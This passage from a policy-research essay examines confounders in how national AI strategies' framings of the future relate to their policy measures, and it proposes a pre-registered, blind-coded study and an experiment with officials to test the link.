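In the bottom row, exploratory strategies are linked to more regulation because most of them come from rich countries, which regulate more anyway. That row alone doesn't show that exploration encourages regulation.

The type of state could have a similar effect. Azin and Zandhessami found that state-directed countries emphasised roadmapping more and also favoured new institutions and demonstration projects. A government's habit of directing the economy may well lead it both to write goals and to build institutions, so the goals need not lead to the institutions. Tran cites Hälterlein's study of the slogan "AI made in Germany", which traces the German strategy's human-centred language to ordoliberalism, a German tradition in which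 the state sets a firm legal framework for markets. That tradition could account for both the language and a preference for rules.

A strategy's publication year matters because technology and policy fashions change together. A ministry writing in 2018 could not have planned for large language models, and by 2025 it could hardly avoid them or the computing power they need. Strategies from those years would differ in both framing and measures even if officials had never connected one with the other.

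Policy measures may also shape the framing, as in Canada, where the budget for the first strategy came before any vision that could have justified it. Bareis and Katzenbach suspect that funding locks governments into an imagined future. If so, the data centres that a ministry paid for under its first strategy would influence how it describes the future in its second.

### A study that could settle the matter

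Counting alone will probably not be enough. A researcher would need nearly 80 strategies in each group, more than 150 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the example (49% against 27%). Only 95 countries had a strategy at the end of 2025, and controlling for income, type of state and year would leave even fewer to compare.

Researchers could instead compare each government with itself, since income and type of state change little between editions. The study would look at governments whose framing changed, for instance from one expected future to several, and check whether their measures changed more than those of governments whose framing stayed the same. It would need four safeguards:

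1. The researchers publish their predictions before they read anything, for example that more exploration brings more review dates and monitoring. Otherwise, with three framings and ten instruments, some pair will match by luck.
2. One team codes the framings from texts without the lists of measures or the country's name. Another codes the measures without seeing the framings.
3. The second team takes the measures from laws, budgets and agencies' mandates, not from the strategy. If both come from one document, a ministry that writes well will seem to match its measures to its vision.
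4. The researchers date everything, including drafts and budget decisions. A measure that a finance ministry approved a year before the first draft cannot be an effect of the wording.

Prabhakar and colleagues offer a model for the third safeguard. They assess a country's whole set of official instruments, tie each score to the provision that supports it, and record missing evidence and the date they stopped collecting. They also separate legal force from detail, because a voluntary guideline can be more detailed than a law without being binding. So far they compare only seven countries and the EU, and they measure what governments promise. Tran concludes that policy texts are a better guide to what governments intend than to what they carry out, so the study should also check what each government had spent and enforced two or three years later.

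Such a comparison could still miss something that changed at the same time as the framing, such as a new minister who favours both scenarios and sandboxes. Researchers could rule that out with an experiment in which 300 officials receive the same evidence about AI and clerical jobs but are randomly assigned to different framings. One hundred would read a forecast, one hundred a set of alternative futures and one hundred a goal. Each official would then divide 100 points among measures such as retraining, monitoring, subsidies and law. If officials' answers typically varied by about 20 points on each measure, the experiment would usually detect a difference of eight points between groups.

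Officials in an experiment do not have to defend their choice to a finance minister, and the cases from Burkina Faso and Bangladesh suggest that framings disappear at about that stage. A ministry could run a more realistic test by giving two drafting teams the same budget and evidence, having one start from a forecast and the other from several scenarios, and sending both drafts through the usual rounds of approval. Comparing the measures in the two drafts before and after approval would show whether the framing had made a difference and whether any difference remained after approval.
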